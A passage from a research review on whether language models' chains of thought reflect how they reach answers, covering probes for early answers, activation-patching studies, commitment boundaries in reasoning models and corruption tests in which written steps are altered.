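which is highest when s equals d₁ + d₂. For 3 and 2, the totals 4, 5 and 6 score 12, 12.5 and 12, so the probe outputs 5. For 3 and 1, the totals 3, 4 and 5 score 7.5, 8 and 7.5, so it outputs 4. Both outputs are correct even though the model has not added anything. (Kudo's problems also include subtraction, where a probe with fixed weights like these would do worse.)

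*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows that models carry such copies. The study used ten versions of each word problem, identical except for the last digit of one number, so any difference in later activations must come from that digit. Once the average activation across the ten versions was subtracted, a probe at the last token of the prompt could identify the digit (chance is 10%) with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three models and over 90% in a fourth.

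An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, scored only 12% to 27% on the same problems. Even with 45,000 training questions, the best one reached only 52%. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. Its success is also weak evidence that the model computed the value, because every input that Shalev Merin varied left a trace at the last token, including an irrelevant colour word.

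### What remains after the control

Shalev Merin then repeated part of Kudo's experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. The ordinary probe again decoded B's value before the chain, with 64% accuracy. To test what the model uses, Shalev Merin replaced the activations at the end of B's equation with those from a partner problem and let the model write a short chain such as "B = 5, A = 6".

| What was replaced | Pairs in which the model wrote the partner's B |
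|---|---|
| The whole vector | 96% |
| Only the directions for the copied digit | 96% |
| Only the directions for B, with the copied digit removed | 2% |

Almost the whole effect came from the copied digit, partly because the edited token is the digit itself. This test therefore provides little evidence about values the model might store elsewhere.

The probe was 12 to 38 percentage points more accurate than it could be if the model held only separate copies of the inputs, so the model combines the digits in some way before it writes. If this combination were B, it should change from a sum to a difference when the problem changes from addition to subtraction, but the test for this was inconclusive. Shalev Merin concludes that these methods cannot determine whether the model already holds B before it writes a chain of thought.

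For direct answers the evidence is clearer, thanks to pairs that share an answer but differ in B:

| Problem | B | A |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |
| A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1 | 4 | 6 |

Shalev Merin replaced the activations of the five tokens between B's equation and the answer, in every layer, with those from the partner problem. If those tokens carried B = 4 into the top problem, the model would add it to that problem's 1 and answer 5, which is wrong for both problems. This happened in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the digit's own token had the predicted effect in 88% to 90% of pairs, so the method can detect a value that the model uses.

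The model therefore doesn't work out B and pass it along by itself, even on problems it answers correctly without written steps. It seems to combine the digits close to the point where it answers. In pairs with different answers, replacing the five tokens produced the partner's answer in 8% of cases, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. A weak early answer is still possible, but this result supports Kudo and colleagues more than their own probe does.

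### Where answers settle in long reasoning

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains before answering, provide a different way to study timing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut each chain after every sentence and forced the model to answer at that point. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase,

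Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

They tested three models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. The answer usually emerged suddenly. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. After the boundary, models often kept checking and questioning their answer, but the forced answer hardly changed.

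Some models reached other confident answers before the boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, mathematics chains with these intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains that went straight to the final answer. So the text before the boundary often records a real change of answer.

Scalena and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise the boundary from the activations and stop the reasoning there. This reduced median chain length by up to 55%, depending on the model and benchmark. Accuracy sometimes fell substantially, although they describe the loss as negligible. On logic puzzles, one model's accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while its chains became only 6% shorter.

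Scalena and colleagues discarded every chain whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so their study cannot show whether answers are present before the first step. Their results describe when the model's answer settles for questions that need written steps.

### Reachable answers and finished ones

Forcing an answer can also misrepresent what the model has worked out. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut chains of thought off at 10% of their length and compared forced answers with free continuations, where the model keeps reasoning. Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in at least six of eight free continuations on 70% of mathematics problems, but forcing an answer worked on only 34%.

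Free continuations give the model time to finish the calculation, so their success doesn't support Wang and Zhu's interpretation that models have the answer before they can say it. In one problem, f(x) = 2ˣ and the model has to find √(f(f(f(f(1))))), which is 256. All eight continuations got it right, but the forced answer was 4, the value of f(f(1)). The model had probably reached an intermediate result and needed more steps.

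### The answer or the next word

A probe applied inside a chain of thought may also seem to detect the final answer when it is only detecting the next word. When a model writes about several candidate answers, its activations just before each name must contain the information needed to write that name.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated answer decodability from decision using synthetic puzzles with several possible answers. They used chains in which the model had not yet named the right candidate when it first named a wrong one. At the token just before that wrong candidate, they trained one probe to identify it and another to identify the final answer.

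| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97% (23%) | 22% (19%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% (24%) | 24% (19%) |

In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the final answer scored at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote that answer in its conclusion, and 86% one token before. On these puzzles, then, a high probe score mostly means that the model is about to write the answer. When Han and colleagues tested the probe by adding artificial answer signals to the activations, it detected them even at a tenth of full strength, although a real signal might take a different form.

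Han and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. As Qwen3-8B reasoned, a probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the next option. The final answer could be decoded even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was predicting the model's answer rather than the correct one. However, they changed the model, the task and the probe between the two experiments, and their attempt to separate the effects of these changes failed because some probes did not train properly.

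### A readable answer is not yet a decision

Even if a model's state before the reasoning is written does predict the final answer, it may reflect only a tendency toward that answer. If the answer is already settled, that early state should control the final answer, and the reasoning should not change it.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo then had a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, read Qwen's activations just before the recommendation. In five of six runs where Qwen went on to recommend driving, the second model reported "walk". Six runs on one question are only suggestive, but they show how an answer read from the activations can differ from the one the model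 gives.

Cox's yes-or-no tasks provide stronger evidence. On anachronisms, the early probe almost perfectly predicted the answer the model would reach through its own reasoning, but that answer was not yet fixed. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, the answer changed in 52% to 78% of cases.

### Task, difficulty and answer format

The studies seem to contradict one another mainly because they ask different kinds of question.

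| Task | Possible answers | When the final answer becomes readable | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms, social norms, sports | Yes or no | Before the first step | Cox and colleagues |
| Logical deduction | Yes or no | Partly before the first step | Cox and colleagues |
| MMLU | Four options | During the reasoning, sometimes before any option appears | Han and colleagues |
| Synthetic puzzles | Several names | Just before the model writes it | Han and colleagues |
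| Two-step arithmetic | A digit | As the model writes it | Kudo and colleagues |

Whether the answer is present before the steps probably depends most on the type of task. A model can often judge whether a sentence is anachronistic while reading it. An iPhone at Iwo Jima, for example, stands out at once. Applying the unembedding matrix to the probe vector w for the anachronism task gave words such as "impossible", which suggests that the probe detects this impression rather than a planned answer. Arithmetic leaves no such impression, because the answer depends on a result the model has not yet computed.

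Answer format makes the difference look larger than it is. A yes-or-no probe can get a high AUC by scoring "yes" cases only slightly above "no" cases, whereas a probe for a digit has to pick the right one of ten, so an AUC of 0.9 and an accuracy of 50% can't be compared directly. But format can't explain all the variation between tasks, because the AUC was much lower for logical deduction than for the other yes-or-no tasks.

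Problem difficulty also affects when the answer becomes available. Wang and Zhu found that the right answer became reliably reachable after 13% of the chain on the easiest mathematics problems and 63% on the hardest. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty, but their results may understate the effect of difficulty because they removed the questions that models could answer without reasoning.

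The kind of model also matters. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on gpt-oss-20b, the early probe was considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than random directions did. They suggest that training on long reasoning makes a model rely more on what it writes. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, also found that instruction-tuned, reasoning and distilled models differ in how they rely on written steps for tasks such as commonsense reasoning.

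These boundaries will probably move as models improve. Greenblatt's results show that newer models can directly answer chained questions that older models could answer only with written steps. If a model can produce an answer in one forward pass, it could form that answer before it starts to write, so early answers may become common on harder questions.

### An early answer can come from a lookup

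An early answer may come from a multi-step lookup rather than a shortcut. One of Cox's sports questions asks whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. A model could look up Mbappé's sport, football, and then recall that going in "studs up" is a kind of football tackle, or it could associate the name directly with the phrase. Either way, the probe would read "yes" before the model wrote its reasoning.

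None of these studies changes the bridge entity before a chain of thought to distinguish the two. The closest test is Shalev Merin's, in which Qwen2.5-7B directly answered questions about the capital of the country containing a given city. Replacing the country's directions at the city's last token with another country's changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of pairs, which shows a lookup much like the one in Zahedi's swaps.

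As in Zahedi's experiments, the bridge was also readable at the last token of the prompt (92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on), but replacing it there never changed the answer. The probes for early answers read activations at the same position, just before the model begins to write, so finding "football" there would not show that the model had used it to reach its early answer.

On the Dallas question, a researcher could replace the model's representation of Texas with that of California at the word "Dallas", then probe for the answer at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. An early answer of Sacramento would point to a lookup. If the early answer stayed Austin, the model probably took a shortcut, provided that the same replacement changes the answer to Sacramento when the model answers directly.

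## What happens when a written step is changed

To test whether a model's answer depends on a written step, researchers change the step, for example by replacing "Texas" with "California", and check whether the answer changes to match. A probe can show when the answer becomes readable from the model's activations, but not whether it depends on the written step.

A model that still answers Austin after "Texas" is changed to "California" may have used the original step. That step agreed with everything else the model could draw on, while the edited step conflicts with it, so a model that normally reads "Texas" from its own text might still reject "California".

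### The tests of 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran two early versions of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, they cut the chain off after each sentence and made the model answer. In the corruption test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued the chain from there.

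In one problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the 24% in its written reasoning was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

The results varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. It changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model already scored at least 82% on those sets without a chain of thought. The corruption test ranked the tasks almost identically. On most tasks, larger models depended less on what they had written, as we would expect if they could answer more of the questions directly.

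### Ignoring, correcting or following an error

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, by Renee Jia and Di Mu, applies the corruption test on a larger scale. Jia and Mu take questions that a model answered correctly in at least three written steps. They change one step about 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, delete everything after it, and make the model continue.

In their worked example, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, which makes 8. The altered step has her buying 7 more, with "5 + 7 = 12". The model can then do one of three things:

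- ignore the error and write that she has 8 apples
- correct it by pointing out that the problem says 3, not 7
- follow it and write that she has 12.

The experiment used seven kinds of change. Two were for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems: altering a number and swapping an operation. The other five were for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks: asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one, reversing a conclusion, adding a misleading analogy and contradicting a premise. The table shows how often each model followed the error.

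| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

When no step was changed, Gemma answered 86.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly, 74.8% of the MMLU questions and 57.9% of the BBH questions. It therefore followed errors more often on tasks where it was less accurate. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three and followed more errors on each. The pattern also holds within MMLU, where every question has the same format. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, one of its best subjects, and about half of those in college mathematics, one of its worst.

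### Difficulty or the kind of error

GSM8K differs from the other two datasets in both difficulty and the kind of change made to the written step. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations of difficulty and kind of change on Gemma, using BBH's multistep arithmetic as the hard task.

| Change | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

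A regression on 28,584 continuations attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of change. The table doesn't support such a lopsided split, because on multistep arithmetic the kind of change makes a difference of 46 percentage points. The regression treats that task as a separate, hardest level and has only numerical changes at that level, so it counts this difference as an effect of difficulty.

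Both kinds of error had more effect on the harder task, so difficulty clearly matters. But an error seems to do the most damage when it also changes a value that the next step needs. On BBH's logic and counting tasks, numerical changes had no more effect than the other kind of error, and Gemma followed 16% to 19% of them. The size of the error mattered little, since adding 1 to a number in multistep arithmetic misled Gemma about as often as doubling it.

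### What counts as following

Jia and Mu count any wrong final answer as following the error, but on hard tasks an odd sentence could cause a wrong answer even if the model doesn't use its content. A stricter test would count only the answer that the altered step implies, such as 12 apples, just as replacing Texas with California succeeds only if the model answers Sacramento.

A partial check is whether the words and numbers introduced by the edit reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, 38% reappeared when the model followed the error and 27% when it ignored the error. On BBH, only 1.7% and 0.8% did, so there is little sign that the model took up the altered content there.

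The BBH rate is probably also too high. Two people checked 35 BBH continuations that the automatic scoring had labelled as following the error, and found that 14 reached the right answer. If the same proportion held across the dataset, Gemma's rate would fall from 40.9% to about 25%, barely above its rate on MMLU. The multistep arithmetic result should be unaffected, because its scoring compares whole numbers. That result and the differences between MMLU subjects are therefore better evidence than the averages for the three datasets.

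The division between ignored and corrected errors is much less stable. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the continuations, and tried four versions of its instructions on the 15,336 in which Gemma had not followed the error. The share classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Much depends on how the instructions treat a continuation that uses 3 without comment after the altered step gives 7.

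The two people labelled 500 continuations. They agreed with each other on 97.4% of them but with the published labels on only 76%, mostly because they labelled errors as ignored that the paper had labelled as corrected. The paper's overall figures for Gemma, 45% ignored and 27% corrected, therefore probably understate how often Gemma ignores errors. Even accurate labels describe only the text. When a model uses the 3 without comment, they can't show whether it compared the 3 with the 7 and rejected the 7, or never used the altered step.

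### Models trained to reason

DeepSeek reasons at length before it writes a numbered solution, and Jia and Mu changed only the numbered solution. If the earlier reasoning was still in the context, the model could have taken the right values from there, which may explain its low rates.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the long reasoning itself in nine such models. Their changes ranged from paraphrases and random characters to invented mathematical facts. On problems that all nine models had originally solved, the models usually still reached the right answer in at least five of eight continuations. Larger models recovered more often, and early changes did more harm than late ones.

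The models often expressed doubt as they recovered, using words such as "wait", and noise or errors sometimes more than tripled the length of the chain. These models therefore seem to recover largely by working through the problem again in writing. Their final answers could still depend heavily on written steps other than the altered one.

### An answer left in the text

Some studies change one step and keep the rest of the chain. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026), GPT-4o mini wrote a mistaken version of each step, and the tested model answered again from the full chain with only that step replaced. However, later steps may still contain the original result. Given "Dallas is in California. The capital of Texas is Austin. The answer is Austin", a model can just copy "Austin".

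Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, made Qwen 2.5-3B stop and answer partway through its own chains on GSM8K. The model was right 1.5% of the time with no steps, 2% after one, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the complete chain. It evidently needs the steps to work out the answer, which agrees with the probing results on arithmetic described earlier.

When given a finished chain, however, the same model relied mostly on the last line, which consists of "The answer is" and a number. Garcia combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong last lines.

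| Reasoning | Last line | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% |

When Qwen 2.5-7B was given correct reasoning with a wrong last line, it gave the wrong answer every time. Larger models mostly copied the wrong answer less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so in 30% of cases and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. In a milder version of the test, the 7B model copied the wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer came at the end of the chain, but only 2% when it came before the question.

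When a model copies the answer stated in its chain of thought, the results of a corruption study can be misleading in two ways. Changing a middle step leaves the stated answer intact, so the step looks unnecessary even if the model needed it to work out the answer. Changing the last step alters the stated answer itself, so the most important reasoning seems to happen at the end of the chain. In Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the last third of the chain lowered accuracy by 76 points, but by only 4 after Garcia replaced the answer sentence with a neutral placeholder. The placeholder may also have left less in that third to corrupt, so the experiments with conflicting answers provide less ambiguous evidence.

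Garcia presents this comparison as a re-run of the 2023 corruption test, but the procedures differ. Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after the mistake, so no old answer remained later in the chain for it to copy. Their truncation test is more vulnerable to copying, because the last sentence of a chain often names the chosen option. On AQuA, the model rarely gave its original answer until the last two steps were included. Some of that late change could come from the model copying the stated answer.

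### Three reasons for an unchanged answer

If the model still answers Austin after the text says that Dallas is in California, there are three main possibilities. The model may use a shortcut that associates "Dallas" directly with "Austin". It may recompute the answer with an internal lookup that starts from "Dallas" in the question. Or it may copy the answer, or the state, from elsewhere in the text. Copying can be part of a sound or a poor method, depending on how the copied text got there.

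On the apple problem, a direct association is unlikely, because nothing links an invented shopping trip to the number 8. Jia and Mu attribute the ignored errors on GSM8K to arithmetic shortcuts that reach the answer without using the altered text. But Garcia's 3B and 7B models could answer only about 1.5% of GSM8K problems without any steps. Gemma is a different and somewhat larger model, but it probably can't recompute most of these answers in one pass. It more likely takes the 5 and the 3 from the question, redoes the altered step and writes the remaining steps as usual. In that case, the answer depends on the chain as a whole, even though changing one step has no effect.

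Copying explains some failures in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025). Zhu, Wang and Sui trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write out long multiplication, then changed single digits in its working. In 8493 × 7, the first product is 21, so the model carries 2. When they changed the carried digit to 4, the next digit went up by 2 and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the altered working implied.

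When the model multiplied 7967 by 1, changing a carried digit altered the next digit of the working but not the result, apparently because the model copied 7967 from the problem. Cases like this, mostly multiplication by 0 or 1, were the largest group of failed interventions.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, control for information repeated in earlier steps. They slightly change the numbers in a step, ask for the final answer straight afterwards, and measure how far the probability of the original answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

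score = ½(|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|).

If a step has an effect only when the earlier steps are damaged, those earlier steps probably contained the same information. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. On competition mathematics, about 35% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those in Qwen3.6-35B were decorative.

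Many low-scoring steps are probably redundant, since removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy in the model tested. But a step can also score low because it comes too early in the solution. If the model has to answer after step 2 of a ten-step problem, the right answer may be improbable whether or not step 2 is correct, even if every later step depends on it. Consistent with this, later steps scored higher on average, and most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations.

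### Changing the text and the internal bridge together

A better test would make each possible source of the answer lead to a different answer. For example, the model could answer the Dallas question by continuing from "Dallas is in California. The capital of that state is". The researcher would also replace the model's internal representation of Texas with that of Georgia, and add an earlier line that gives the answer as Denver.

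| Source of the answer | What the researcher sets | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written step | California | Sacramento |
| Internal recomputation | Georgia | Atlanta |
| Direct association | Nothing; "Dallas" stays | Austin |
| Copying a stated answer | Denver | Denver |

Because several paths can contribute to the answer at once, the researcher should compare the scores of all four cities as well as noting which city wins. Trials with only one or two of the changes would show how much each change contributes.

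The internal replacement has to cover both places where "Dallas" appears, the question and the altered step, because the model could form Texas at either one. It should change only the part of the vector that represents the state, so that it doesn't also insert the answer. As in the test of early answers proposed above, the researcher must first check that the replacement changes the direct answer, here from Austin to Atlanta.

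The answer "Austin" would be the hardest outcome to interpret, since it could come from a direct association between the city and Austin or from a remaining trace of Texas. Comparing cities that often appear in text alongside their state capital with cities that rarely do would help distinguish the two explanations. A direct association should be stronger for the first group, while a trace of the state should affect both groups about equally.

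For arithmetic, the researcher would also need to know which intermediate value the model uses. Shalev Merin studied a looped model on problems such as 30 + 30 − 13, where the sum of the first two numbers never appears in the text. The sum could be read from the model slightly more often than copies of the inputs could explain. Replacing it changed the digit the model wrote in only about 4% of pairs, while replacing the answer did so in 91%. A model may therefore recompute an answer without using the intermediate value a person would expect, in which case changing that value would not reveal the recomputation.

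No published study appears to have run the combined test. Existing work covers parts of it. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, leave the text alone and replace the activations at the written steps with those from a run without chain-of-thought. They then compare how far the answer's log probability falls (D_steps) with the fall after the same replacement at random other positions (D_random):

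index = (D_steps − D_random) / (D_steps + D_random),

with negative values set to zero. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the average across layers ranged from 0 in Qwen3-4B to 0.12 in a small Phi model. A low value could mean that the model bypassed its written steps. But as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out, attention may already have carried the information to other positions by the layer they altered. Their index also can't tell a direct association from recomputation.

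Zhao and colleagues change both the text and the activations in the same trial. They found a direction in activation space that separates steps with large effects from steps with small ones. Adding this direction to the activations of an altered step could make a model follow an error it had ignored, and subtracting it could make a model ignore an error it had followed.

Jia and Mu had much less success with a similar idea. Steering along a single direction while the model wrote its continuation never reliably changed how it handled the error. Steering along eight directions at once changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases in which Gemma had followed the error. Zhao and colleagues may have had more success because they steered the altered step itself, where the model reads the error.

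Both studies use steering to try to change how much the model relies on a written step. Steering doesn't replace the internal bridge with a different one, so it can't show where the answer comes from when the model ignores the text. The combined test looks feasible on small open models. Zahedi and colleagues have already swapped states inside Gemma-3-4B-it and redirected its direct answers, so the remaining work would be to make the same swap while the model continues from an altered chain.
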